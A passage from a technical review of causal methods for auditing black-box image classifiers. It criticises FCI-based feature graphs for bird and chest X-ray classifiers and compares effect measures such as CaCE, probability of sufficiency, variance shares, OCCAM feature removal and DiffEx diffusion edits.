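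The direction of the resulting error depends on a detail of the software. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts in a table are from the counts expected if the two variables were independent. If they are independent, the statistic should average about (r − 1)(c − 1), the degrees of freedom of a table with r rows and c columns. The test reports dependence if the statistic is much larger than that.

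Suppose that 100 combinations each contain two photographs, which differ in both wing shape and predicted label. Such pairs contain no information about whether shape and label are dependent, but each looks like a perfect association and adds 2 to the statistic, for a total of 200. If the software ignores empty rows and columns, each pair has one degree of freedom, so the expected total is 100 and 200 looks like overwhelming evidence of dependence. If the software counts the full table of six wing shapes and nine labels, each pair has 40 degrees of freedom, so the expected total is 4,000 and 200 looks like no evidence at all. The first convention makes FCI keep edges that it should delete, and the second makes it delete edges that it should keep.

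### Copies of the same photograph

The bootstrap causes a different error. A replicate of 3,538 rows contains only about 2,240 different photographs. The remaining rows are copies, which the chi-squared test counts as independent observations.

Suppose that a feature and the predicted label are independent among birds in general. The original photographs will still show a slight association by chance. A bootstrap replicate reproduces this association, because it draws from those photographs, and then adds a new chance association of its own. In large samples the statistic therefore averages about twice its degrees of freedom, and the test reports dependence far more often than the intended 5 per cent. For tests with no other feature held fixed, the error rates are roughly as follows:

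| Feature | Codes | Degrees of freedom | False reports of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill length | 4 | 24 | 79% |
| Colours, patterns, bill shape | 5 | 32 | 88% |
| Size, wing shape | 6 | 40 | 93% |
| Tail shape | 7 | 48 | 96% |

Holding features fixed adds degrees of freedom and raises these error rates further, as long as the tables are reasonably full. The rates are lower for the X-rays because their features and labels have only two values each. With one degree of freedom, the error rate at a significance level of 0.01 is about 7 per cent.

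Copies therefore make FCI keep too many edges, especially for features with many codes. Tail shape has the most codes of the 26 features, and wing shape and size tie for second. Two of these three are among the most stable features in the 2025 version, which may be a coincidence. Features with more codes also lose less information when the attributes are merged, which would give them a legitimate advantage. Wing pattern has no more codes than the colours, so copies cannot explain why it did better than wing colour.

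An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing subsamples without putting photographs back, like the random halves in the search for flowering genes. Half of the bird photographs would be 1,769 different ones, but these smaller samples would leave even less data in tables that are already nearly empty.

### Controls with nothing wrong

For the X-ray experiment, Sani and colleagues chose only controls with "no findings" in their reports. If the extracted features agree with the reports, this selection makes all seven features 0 in every control, so the table contains no patient who has an effusion, or any other finding, without pneumonia.

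Suppose 10 per cent of a hospital's patients have a lung mass, whether or not they have pneumonia. In a sample chosen like this one, about 12 of the 120 patients with pneumonia would have a mass and none of the 119 controls would. The chi-squared statistic would be 12.5, a value that chance alone would produce or exceed in about one in 2,500 samples, even though masses and pneumonia are unrelated in the hospital. A finding needs to appear in only seven of the 120 pneumonia images to be significantly associated with the true label at the 0.01 level.

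The structure is the same as with the blurred photographs in the previous section:

finding → included in the sample ← pneumonia

Patients with a finding enter the sample only if they also have pneumonia. Inclusion is a collider, and the analysis conditions on it because the table contains only included patients. Sani and colleagues do not account for such selection.

The choice of controls also makes the findings look related. If effusion and atelectasis occur independently, each in 30 per cent of the pneumonia patients, then about 11 of the 239 patients have both, compared with about five expected if the findings were independent across the whole sample.

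Any prediction that resembles the true label will share these artificial associations. FCI's ability to detect each one depends partly on how common the finding is among the pneumonia patients. Atelectasis, infiltration and effusion might stand out only because they are the most common. Counting the seven findings in the 120 pneumonia images would show whether this is plausible. Infiltration is also doubtful because the word usually refers to a hazy shadow on the lung, which is often how pneumonia itself looks in an X-ray. It may be closer to another name for the diagnosis than to a separate feature.

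The classifier may well still use all three findings. It learned from images chosen in the same way, in which anything abnormal meant pneumonia, so it could do well by detecting any abnormality. But heart failure can also cause fluid around the lungs (an effusion), and a classifier that responds to the fluid would raise false alarms for those patients. The sample can't be used to check for this mistake because it includes no patients who have an effusion without pneumonia. Controls drawn from all patients without pneumonia, including those with other findings, could have shown how the classifier treats an effusion by itself.

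### A graph of the birds or of the classifier

Two bird classifiers could both always be right even if one recognised birds by their wings and the other by their usual backgrounds. They would give the same labels to the same photographs, so their tables would be identical and FCI would return the same graph for both. That graph would depend only on how the features relate to the nine groups of birds, not on how either classifier works.

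FCI would not be wrong about either classifier. A bird's group influences both its wings and the background, so it is a hidden common cause of wing shape and the second classifier's predictions, and the edge wing shape o→ Ŷ allows for this. In the caption to their X-ray graph, Sani and colleagues describe features with → or o→ edges as "likely causes", but an o→ edge by itself does not justify the word "likely".

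The real bird classifier makes mistakes, but the table may contain few of them. Sani and colleagues drew their replicates from the whole bird dataset and do not mention leaving out the photographs used to train the network. There were probably 2,489 of these. (They give the number as 2,849, but the three parts of the dataset would then add up to more than its 3,538 photographs, so two digits were apparently swapped.) Networks of this kind can usually learn to label nearly all their training images correctly. If this one did, and labelled 86.57 per cent of the other 1,049 photographs correctly, then its predictions match the true groups in 96 per cent of the table and differ for only about 140 photographs. By the same reasoning, the X-ray table would contain about 14 wrong predictions. Leaving out the training images would show more accurately how the classifier treats new photographs, but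 the tests already have too few photographs to work with.

A simple check would help. An auditor could repeat the whole analysis with the true group, Y, in place of the predicted one, keep all the settings the same, and compare the stability of each feature:

| Stable edge to Ŷ | Stable edge to Y | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The classifier may use the feature, or the feature may merely differ between groups of birds |
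| Yes | No | The edge reflects something about the classifier, although possibly an unrecorded feature that it uses |
| No | Yes | The feature differs between groups, but the classifier may not rely on it |
| No | No | There is no sign that the feature matters to either |

For this run, the auditor would have to keep the rule that the last column cannot cause the features. The rule is false for Y, because a bird's group influences its wings, but the run is meant to show which edges appear without a classifier, not to discover the causes of Y.

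If wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape are also the most stable features for Y, the graph would not be evidence that the classifier uses them, because a classifier that looked only at backgrounds could have produced the same graph. The classifier may still use them, since a good classifier ought to use whatever distinguishes the groups.

One argument does favour the published result. If the classifier relied on backgrounds, then holding other bird features fixed would not fully block the path

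wing colour ← group → background → Ŷ

With enough data, any feature that differs between the groups, including wing colour, would then tend to keep its edge to the prediction. The lack of a stable edge for wing colour is therefore evidence against such a classifier, but only if FCI deleted the edge because wing colour and the prediction were independent given other features. With an average of a tenth of a photograph per cell, FCI may just as well have deleted it because the test could not detect a dependence.

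The auditor could extend the check with a placebo column, made by copying the true groups and changing about 140 of them at random, so that the column agrees with the truth as often as the classifier does. The changes could also follow the classifier's pattern of mistakes, for example by relabelling terns as gulls as often as the classifier makes that mistake. The placebo depends on a photograph only through the bird's true group. If wing shape is as stable for the placebo as for the real predictions, its stability is no evidence that the classifier looks at wings. This requires another 50 runs of FCI, but no new photographs, annotations or queries.

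## Measuring how much a feature changes the prediction

To measure how much a feature such as wing shape affects the bird classifier's predictions, an auditor has to compare the classifier's outputs with the feature present and with it absent. Even a correct causal graph doesn't show the size of the effect, because the arrow from wing shape to the prediction looks the same whether changing the wing shape alters 1% or 90% of the labels. The stability of an edge measures only how often FCI finds it.

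### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal and colleagues define the Causal Concept Effect (CaCE) of a feature C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here, I is an image and f(I) is the classifier's output for it, usually the probability of some class. C is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. If striped wings have a CaCE of 0.3 on "sparrow", the average probability of "sparrow" is 0.3 higher when every bird has striped wings than when none does. Goyal and colleagues point out that CaCE is another name for the average causal effect. For a feature with more than two values, such as colour, they choose one value as a base and average the differences between it and the others.

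Both averages depend on g, the process that turns features into images. The definition assumes that g can change C without changing the other features, and the simulation with shapes shows how much the result can depend on that assumption.

### Two effects of one vertical bar

The shape classifier that Sani and colleagues built predicts 1 exactly when it detects both a horizontal and a vertical bar. In the equations that generate their test images, a vertical bar also makes a horizontal bar more likely, and the true label influences both. The equations imply these percentages:

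| True label | Share of images | Vertical bar present | Horizontal bar present, given a vertical one | Horizontal bar present, given no vertical one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 24.4% | 61.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 26.1% |

Suppose the program puts a vertical bar in every image before it decides about the horizontal bars. Assuming perfect detection, the share of images with both bars, and so with the prediction 1, is

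0.6 × 0.616 + 0.4 × 0.888 = 0.72

Without vertical bars, no image gets the prediction 1, so the effect is 0.72.

Now suppose someone paints a vertical bar into every finished image and leaves the rest alone. The prediction becomes 1 only where there is already a horizontal bar. That is the case in 20.1 per cent of the images with true label 0 (0.244 × 0.616 + 0.756 × 0.067) and 73.9 per cent of those with true label 1 (0.763 × 0.888 + 0.237 × 0.261). The effect is therefore

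0.6 × 0.201 + 0.4 × 0.739 = 0.42

Changing the vertical bar in the process that generates the image has an effect of 0.72. Its CaCE is only 0.42 because CaCE edits the image itself, overwriting one feature and leaving the others as they were. Comparing images that have a vertical bar with images that don't gives 0.80, which is larger than either effect because the true label makes both bars more likely.

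For horizontal bars, both interventions give 0.45, since horizontal bars don't influence vertical ones. So the vertical bar has a larger effect than the horizontal bar when the intervention lets features influence one another, but a slightly smaller effect when it doesn't. A ranking of features by effect means little unless the auditor says which intervention was used.

The size of the effect also depends on the type of output. If the classifier returns its probability instead of a label, the two effects of the vertical bar shrink to about 0.46 and 0.26. Adding a vertical bar to an image that already has a horizontal one flips the label from 0 to 1, but raises the probability only from about 0.45 to 0.75.

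### Estimating the effect with a generator

Nobody can rerun the process that produced a collection of photographs, so Goyal and colleagues approximate it with a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model with two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a short code (strictly, a probability distribution over codes), and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Both parts also receive the feature C and the true class L. Since the decoder gets C separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, so changing C while keeping the code fixed should ideally change only that feature.

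They use the model in two ways. Dec-CaCE needs only the decoder:

1. Draw a code at random and choose a class.
2. Decode it twice, once with C = 1 and once with C = 0.
3. Send both images to the classifier and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Average the differences over many codes.

EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image instead. It encodes the image, flips C, decodes the result, and compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the new version. In one example, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.88 to "woman" for a photograph of someone wearing glasses and 0.40 for the version without glasses, so this image contributes 0.48 to the average. In the classifier's training photographs, 95 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men wore glasses. With EncDec-CaCE, but not Dec-CaCE, an auditor can also measure the effect on a chosen group of images, such as those the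 classifier got wrong.

Neither estimator uses the classifier's internals. But Goyal and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the classifier's training data, which an outside auditor may not have, and every training image needs an annotation for the feature.

### Tests against a known effect

To check the estimators, Goyal and colleagues made images in which they could change the feature and so compute the true CaCE. In the simplest set, each image contains one bar, the classifier tells horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the feature is the bar's color, red or green. In another, they pasted an object cut out of one photograph into scenes of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes for being easy to confuse, because when the classes were easy to tell apart, classifiers learned to ignore the object, however strongly it was associated with one class.

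They compared the estimators with two baselines. One is the plain association, E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0], which is the CaCE formula without the interventions. The other is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). As Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, TCAV finds the direction in a network's internal activations that best separates images with a feature from images without it. The score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the output for a class. An auditor of a black box couldn't compute this score, because it requires the activations.

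In this table, "99/1" means that 99 per cent of the training images in one class had the feature and 1 per cent of those in the other:

| Feature and bias | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Association | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bar, 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
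| Object in bathroom, 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object in bathroom, 99/1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Object in bathroom, 99/50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Blonde hair, 60/40 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair, 99/1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair, 99/50 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

For bars and bathrooms, where the reference is the true effect, Dec-CaCE is always within about 0.06 of it, while the association is always too high. The association for the bars is close to what the dataset alone would produce. With equal numbers of each kind of bar, a perfectly accurate classifier that ignored colour would have an association of 0.20 at 60/40 and 0.98 at 99/1. The reported values are 0.21 and 1.00.

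TCAV does worst at 60/40, where it gives a score of 0.76 to a colour that has no effect. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class is the cause. The score also isn't on the same scale as an effect. It is the fraction of images in which the output would rise, regardless of how much, so a tiny rise in 76 per cent of the images is enough for a score of 0.76.

They ran a further test on handwritten digits in 13 colours, with each digit tending to appear in its own colour. They measured the average absolute change in the probabilities of the ten digits. This can't exceed 0.2, because a complete switch from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1. When the colour bias was strongest, the true effect was 0.094, and the estimates were 0.097 (Dec-CaCE) and 0.099 (EncDec-CaCE), compared with 0.154 for association. Colour affected a deep network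 more than a simple one. Using a convolutional encoder, a type designed for images, in the generator brought the estimates 8 to 49 per cent closer to the true effect than using a simpler encoder did.

### Why Dec-CaCE does so well

Dec-CaCE probably owes much of its accuracy to the class label. Suppose the decoder has learned its task perfectly, so that the images it produces for a given feature and class are distributed exactly like the real ones. Dec-CaCE is then equal to

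Σ_L P(L) × (E[f(I) | C = 1, L] − E[f(I) | C = 0, L])

This formula measures the association between the feature and the output among images of the same class, averaged over the classes, without any intervention. In the bar, bathroom and digit images, the feature was correlated only with the class, so comparing images within a class was enough to recover the true effect. An auditor with enough real images with and without the feature in each class could have made this comparison without a generator, and it would have been a harder baseline to beat than plain association.

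The formula gives the wrong answer when the feature is correlated with another feature within a class. For the vertical bar in the shapes simulation, it gives 0.72 instead of the CaCE of 0.42, because a decoder that reproduces the data well will add horizontal bars along with vertical ones. If blonde women in a collection wear more makeup than dark-haired women, such a decoder will also add makeup when it lightens the hair. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator may draw cars when it should draw only bicycles, but none of their tests with a known answer includes such a case, so the tests can't show how large the error would be.

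EncDec-CaCE is partly protected from this, because the code of a real photograph can preserve that person's makeup. But the code can also preserve part of the feature that is supposed to change. This may be why EncDec-CaCE finds only about half of the true effect for the bars and bathrooms at 99/1, and almost none of it for the bars at 99/50.

### Blonde hair, without a true value

The last three rows of the table use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and a classifier that labels faces as male or female. The biases are the percentages of women and men with blonde hair. The true effect of hair colour isn't available for comparison, because measuring it would require recolouring these people's hair and photographing them again. The reference instead comes from StarGAN, a network that edits a photograph to match a list of attributes and produces fairly realistic blonde hair.

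EncDec-CaCE agrees with StarGAN to within about 0.01, but this is weak evidence that its estimate is accurate. Goyal and colleagues calculated the StarGAN reference in the same way as EncDec-CaCE, by taking a real photograph, flipping the hair colour and comparing the outputs. If both generators leave traces of the original hair colour, both estimates will be too low and will still agree. EncDec-CaCE also fell well short of the true effect for the bars and bathrooms at 99/1, although it was accurate for the coloured digits. It is safer to conclude that association (0.75 at 99/1) overstates the effect than that the effect is 0.52.

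### What the diagnostic tests can detect

Without a true value to compare against, an auditor needs other reasons to trust a generator. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. In the positive test, the feature is the class label, which should have a large effect on any decent classifier's predictions. In the null test, the auditor assigns each image a dummy feature by coin flip, which should have no effect.

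For the coloured digits, changing the digit had an average effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and the dummy feature had an effect of 0.003. The paper counts both results as passes, but 0.152 is only about three quarters of the maximum, so either the altered digits or the classifier's judgements of them were sometimes wrong.

Goyal and colleagues say that failing a test suggests a serious error, but passing doesn't show that an estimate is correct. For example, in the null test, a coin flip is unrelated to everything in the image, so even a generator that always draws cars alongside bicycles will pass. The positive test shows that the generator can produce recognisable changes, but not that it leaves everything else alone. A generator that turned every 3 into an 8 would do well on this test even if it also changed the digit's colour.

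A harder null test would use a dummy that correlates with something visible. An auditor could copy the bicycle annotations into a new column, change a fifth of them at random, and train a generator on that column without giving it the original annotations. The column has no influence on any photograph, so its true effect is 0. But a generator that treats correlation as influence will add bicycles whenever the dummy is 1, which will change a bicycle classifier's predictions.

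### The probability that a change would be enough

CaCE averages over all images, including those that already have the feature. Someone who objects to the label on a particular photograph may want to know something else, namely whether a change in one feature would have been enough to alter it. Bjøru and colleagues measure this with the probability of sufficiency:

PS = P(Ŷ would be y′ under do(C = c′) | C = c, Ŷ = y)

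The probability of sufficiency is the probability that an image with feature value c and label y would have had label y′ if the feature had been c′. In the shapes simulation, 10 per cent of the images without a vertical bar have a horizontal one, so painting in a vertical bar would be sufficient to change the label for 10 per cent of them. If the vertical bar had been there from the start, a horizontal bar would often have been there too, which raises the figure to 66 per cent. Both figures are lower than the corresponding average effects, 0.42 and 0.72, because images that lack one bar tend to lack the other.

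The framework has three parts: a causal model of the features, a generator α and the classifier h. The generator builds an image x from the features z and from w, which stands for everything else in the picture:

x = α(z, w)

Ŷ = h(x)

The causal model first gives the probability of each combination of features that would have resulted from the change. The generator then produces an image for each combination, with w held fixed, and the classifier labels it. For one photograph, the total probability of the combinations labeled y′ is the probability that the classifier would have output y′ after the change. Averaging this probability over a group of photographs gives a type-level measure.

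The causal model needs more than a graph and a table of frequencies. For example, we might ask whether an image with neither bar would have had a horizontal bar if it had had a vertical one. The frequencies determine how often horizontal bars occur with and without a vertical bar, but not how much the images that would have a horizontal bar in one case overlap with those that would have it in the other. Depending on that overlap, the probability can be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.71. Bjøru and colleagues report an interval like this when they leave the model's equations open, and a single number when they specify them completely.

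They tried the framework on two classifiers of CelebA photographs, with StarGAN as the generator. One classifier labels people as young or not young. Among people labelled young who did not have grey hair, making the hair grey was sufficient to change the label for 31.8 per cent (58.0 per cent of men and 18.1 per cent of women). Adding glasses changed only 0.2 per cent of the labels. They concede that the images with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the result.

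The causal model clearly raised the probability of sufficiency for makeup. The other classifier labels people as attractive or not, and Bjøru and colleagues looked at young women without makeup whom it had not labelled attractive. When only makeup changed, the probability was 0.353. In their causal model, makeup also affects whether the nose looks pointed and the eyebrows arched, and including these effects raised the probability to 0.410. With the equations left open, the interval was 0.401 to 0.442, so the choice of graph mattered more here than the choice of equations.

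In one woman's photograph, ageing the face and adding grey hair or glasses changed the classifier's prediction from "young" to "old", but ageing the face alone did not. Since an older person may or may not have grey hair or glasses, the probability of sufficiency for age was 0.121. A calculation that changed age alone gave 0.

They also compared their measure with TCAV. Arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV score for attractiveness, 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men, but adding them was sufficient to change the label for only 3.4 per cent of women and 0.3 per cent of men. These results are compatible because a feature can raise the output slightly in nearly every image but rarely push it over the threshold.

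At least one result looks like an artefact. Giving young women a five o'clock shadow was sufficient to make the classifier label 13.9 per cent of them "attractive". It would be surprising if stubble alone did this. Bjøru and colleagues mention a plausible cause, which is that StarGAN treats everyone as either young or old, so it can make a person look younger while editing another feature.

All of this requires a lot of prior knowledge. The auditor has to supply the causal graph of the features, and the graph must not contain hidden common causes. For CelebA, Bjøru and colleagues learned the graph partly from the data and used a language model to choose the directions of the arrows. They also assume that the chosen features are independent of everything else in the picture, which is hard to defend when those features are a few of the 40 annotated attributes of the same faces. Their implementation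 uses the whole original photograph as w, which they acknowledge violates this assumption. They judged whether the edits were clean by looking at the generated images.

### Shares of the variation

Averaging can hide an effect. The earlier classifier predicts "sparrow" for streaked birds in bright light and plain birds in dim light. Adding or removing streaks changes every label, but streaks have a CaCE of 0 because their opposite effects in bright and dim light cancel. *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) proposes a measure based on variance, which avoids this cancellation.

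The idea comes from studies of twins, as Gao and Zhao (2024) explain in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*. Imagine that a person has a twin with the same environment but a fresh random draw of genes. If genes have no influence on height, the twins are equally tall. If nothing else has any influence, their heights are as different as those of two strangers. For a classifier, the auditor redraws the random noise in one feature's structural equation, keeps the noise of all other features, and recomputes everything that depends on the redrawn feature. With Ŷ′ for the new prediction, the feature's share is

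ξ = Var(Ŷ − Ŷ′) / (2 Var(Ŷ))

Redrawing the streaks gives a different bird half the time, and every such change reverses the label. The numerator is 1/2, Var(Ŷ) is 1/4, and the share is 1. Lighting also has a share of 1. The shares add up to 2 because the whole effect is an interaction between the two features, which counts towards both. Gao and Zhao also define a share for the interaction itself.

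When the features are independent and fully determine the output, ξ equals Sobol's upper index, a standard tool for finding which inputs most affect an engineering model's output. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applies Sobol's indices to a black-box image classifier by randomly masking regions of the image. This method needs no causal graph, but it explains a prediction by regions, so it again cannot distinguish wing shape from wing pattern.

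Gao and Zhao extend the index to features that influence one another, and for this the auditor has to know the graph. The shapes show how much depends on it. The true label and the two bars would have exactly the same frequencies if horizontal bars influenced vertical ones instead of the reverse, but the shares would be very different:

| Variable | Share if vertical bars influence horizontal ones | Share if horizontal bars influence vertical ones |
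|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| True label | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Two auditors with the same data and classifier would disagree about which bar matters more. Gao and Zhao accept this, and give an example in which a feature's share is 1 under one graph and 0 under another. They think an explanation should depend on what a person believes about the causes.

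The last row of the table shows a different problem. The true label has a share of 0.55 because it influences both bars, even though it is never an input to the classifier. The measure traces variation in the predictions back to where it arises in the world, which may not be the feature the classifier uses. Gao and Zhao defend this with the example of an unauthorised copy of an online video, where they think all the credit should go to the original. But suppose fluid around the lung always determined whether the lung collapsed. A collapsed lung would then have no noise of its own and a share of 0, even for a pneumonia classifier that responded only to the collapsed lung. The CaCE of an edited image would be more useful to an auditor who wants to know what the classifier responds to in the X-ray.

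The measure also requires the noise terms of different variables to be independent, which again excludes hidden common causes. Even then, the data usually determine only a range for ξ. To get a single number, Gao and Zhao assume comonotonicity, which means roughly that the same cases rank high under every setting of the causes. For the shapes, this implies that any image that would have a horizontal bar if the vertical bar were absent would also have it if the vertical bar were present. The true label's share in the table relies on this assumption, but the shares of the two bars do not. In their own application to real data, they explain differences in income by sex, race and education, where the order of causes is less doubtful than among the parts of a bird.

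FCI often can't supply the missing graph because it leaves the direction of some arrows undecided. An auditor could calculate the shares for every graph that fits the data and report the range. For the vertical bar, the range would run at least from 0.20 to 0.57. But it would leave out graphs with hidden common causes, even though the reason for using FCI is that it allows for such causes.

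## Editing and removing features in real photographs

Gao and Zhao's shares depend on a causal graph that the auditor may not have. Without a graph, the auditor can still change the feature in a photograph, send the edited picture to the classifier and compare the output with the one for the original.

Making the edit used to be the hard part. To estimate the Causal Concept Effect, Goyal and colleagues had to train a generator on annotated images from each collection. Auditors can now use models pretrained on very large image collections to find an object in an ordinary photograph and paint over it or change its colour. None of these models needs access to the classifier's internals.

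### Removing a feature

OCCAM, the method of Russo and colleagues, removes features from a photograph one at a time:

1. The classifier scores the photograph, and the program notes the label with the highest score.
2. Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images, lists the features in the photograph.
3. SAM 3, a segmentation model, marks the pixels that belong to each feature. The program drops any feature that SAM 3 cannot find.
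4. LaMa, an inpainting model, erases the marked pixels and fills the gap to match the surroundings.
5. The classifier scores the edited photograph.

The contribution of the feature is the fall in the score of the original label:

s = f(x) − f(x̃)

Here x is the original photograph, x̃ is the edited one and f is the score of that label. If removing the feathers lowers the score for "macaw" from 0.80 to 0.20, the feathers contribute 0.60, or 75 per cent of the original score. If the classifier returns only labels, an auditor could still count how often removing a feature changes the label, but would miss effects too small to change it.

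Russo and colleagues tested the removals on 15,380 photographs for each of three classifier architectures. They compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, an earlier method that reads the classifier's internal activations. For each photograph, they calculated the average percentage drop over all removed features and the largest drop from any one of them:

| Classifier | Average drop, CE-FAM | Average drop, OCCAM | Largest drop, CE-FAM | Largest drop, OCCAM |
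|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.18% | 47.19% | 84.14% | 93.89% |
| ResNet18 | 49.12% | 51.82% | 87.78% | 95.93% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.20% | 49.66% | 87.04% | 96.24% |

The largest drops in confidence are less impressive than they look. If the list of features includes the object itself, erasing the object leaves only the background, so a good classifier should lose nearly all its confidence. Longer lists of features and larger outlines also make a large drop more likely. The test excluded only outlines that covered at least 99 per cent of the picture.

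Size also matters in the earlier macaw example, where features such as "parrot" caused much larger drops than the beak or eye. The outline of a parrot includes its beak and eye, so the large drop for "parrot" shows little more than that the classifier relies on the bird being visible. The small drop for "beak" is more informative because it shows that the classifier can usually recognize the macaw without its beak, although it may still use the beak when the plumage is hidden.

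A fairer comparison would also remove a patch of the same size and shape from elsewhere in the photograph. In a separate experiment with models that match images to text, Russo and colleagues did adjust the ranking for size. They then removed up to three of the top-ranked features from each photograph, starting with the third. As they removed one, two and three features, the accuracy of one CLIP model fell from 69 per cent to 23, 11 and 7, and that of SigLIP, a similar model, fell from 78 per cent to 29, 17 and 14. Without matching patches, it is hard to tell how much of the steep first fall was due to the missing feature and how much to the hole.

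### From single photographs to a summary

OCCAM stores each removal as a record of the photograph, the predicted class, the feature and the change in score. A language model can then query these records to find, for example, the average drop in score when the beak is removed from photographs in one class.

The average effect of removing a feature depends on which photographs are included. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 dog photographs show a collar, and that removing it lowers the score by 50 per cent. Fur appears in all 1,000, and removing a patch of it lowers the score by 5 per cent. Averaged over all 1,000 photographs, the effect of removing collars is only 1 per cent, less than that of removing fur. An auditor looking for hidden biases would want the 50 per cent figure, along with the number of photographs it is based on.

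Another problem with the percentage drops is that they count every rise in the score as zero. Suppose erasing an irrelevant feature raises the score by 10 per cent in half the photographs and lowers it by 10 per cent in the other half. The average change is 0, but the reported average drop is 5 per cent. If a feature counts against the label, so that removing it always raises the score, its reported drop is 0. The records also contain the signed change, which is a better basis for a summary.

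Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, show how to keep the sign when the edits go in both directions. Their program searches for a modified picture x′ that reverses the classifier's decision. Separate models, one for each feature a, then estimate how much of the feature is present in each picture:

φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / range of a

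To combine the results across photographs, they multiply each photograph's φₐ by 1 if the decision changed from no to yes and by −1 if it changed from yes to no, then add the products. Suppose the classifier decides whether a person looks old. If glasses appear when a young face becomes old and disappear when an old face becomes young, both changes add to the total for glasses, while random changes tend to cancel.

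The search requires the classifier's gradients, so it doesn't work on a black box, but the scoring works with modified pictures from any source. However, any feature that changes along with the decision scores highly. If the generator always adds grey hair together with glasses, both features will score highly, even if the classifier ignores one of them.

Russo and colleagues also asked four language models and 30 people to rate written summaries for five classes on a scale from 1 to 5. Summaries based on the structured records averaged 4.78, compared with 4.31 for those based on plain text. But the raters judged how well a summary fitted a set of images, so a claim that the classifier recognises macaws by their beaks would fit photographs of macaws even if the classifier didn't use beaks.

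### Changing a feature instead of deleting it

A program can cut a beak out of a photograph, but it cannot cut out the stripes on a wing without removing the wing too. Since a wing's shape and pattern share one outline, OCCAM would erase the same pixels for both and record the same drop. The same problem arises in an example with volleyball photographs, where "youth" is among the features that most influence SigLIP, because a program probably could not erase youth without erasing the young people.

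Colour, pattern and shape always have some value, so the auditor has to replace one value with another, such as striped with plain. Replacement is often better for body parts too. Real birds have beaks, so an auditor is more likely to want to know how the prediction changes when a hooked beak becomes needle-shaped than when the beak is removed.

Diffusion models can make such replacements. In training, a program adds noise to pictures, and a neural network learns to remove it step by step, often guided by a text description. To edit a photograph, the program works backwards from the picture to noise, then removes the noise using a changed description, such as one with "plain wings".

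*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses this technique to search for influential features. Its method, DiffEx, first has GPT-4 arrange possible features in a hierarchy, with "goatee" and "full beard" under "beard", for example. An editing program then applies each broad feature to a sample of photographs, and the classifier scores the results. DiffEx keeps the few features with the highest average scores, then tries the more specific features under each and keeps those that score higher than the broad one.

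This saves many edits, but it can miss features. If one type of beard raises the score and another lowers it, "beard" may score too low for DiffEx to try either type.

For a classifier of bird species, which also used the CUB photographs, Kazimi and colleagues report these average changes in score:

| Edited feature | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Upperparts colour | 0.55 |
| Head colour | 0.55 |
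| Beak shape | 0.38 |
| Beak colour | 0.37 |
| Wing pattern | 0.29 |
| Eye colour | 0.28 |
| Throat colour | 0.27 |
| Wing colour | 0.26 |
| Crest | 0.13 |
| Feather texture | 0.04 |

Colour ranks first here, whereas Sani and colleagues found no stable edge for wing colour. But this classifier has to distinguish species, not just nine groups, and even here wing colour ranks slightly below wing pattern.

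These numbers depend on the chosen edits. Changing the upperparts repaints much of the bird, while changing the eye affects only a few pixels. The numbers also depend on the new colour or shape, so an auditor should report both the original and its replacement.

DiffEx can still find features that an auditor might not think to test. For example, adding a collar to an image made a classifier of cats and dogs considerably more likely to predict "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs.

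They also tested whether people understood the explanations. Participants picked the correct bird feature 88.4 per cent of the time with DiffEx, 76.5 per cent with an earlier editing method called StylEx, and 53 per cent with highlighted pixels. However, the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the feature, so this is weak evidence that the edits themselves were clearer. In another study, 50 people rated whether an edit had changed only the intended feature, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.16 for birds and 3.20 for faces, barely above the midpoint of 3.

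### When an edit changes something else

If an edit changes two features, the change in the classifier's output is not the effect of either one alone. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that their editing program can make such edits. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trace one form of the problem to a setting that many diffusion models share.

At each step, such a model makes two predictions of the noise in the picture. One prediction, ε(c), uses the requested features c, and the other, ε(∅), uses no description. The program combines them as

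ε = ε(∅) + ω(ε(c) − ε(∅))

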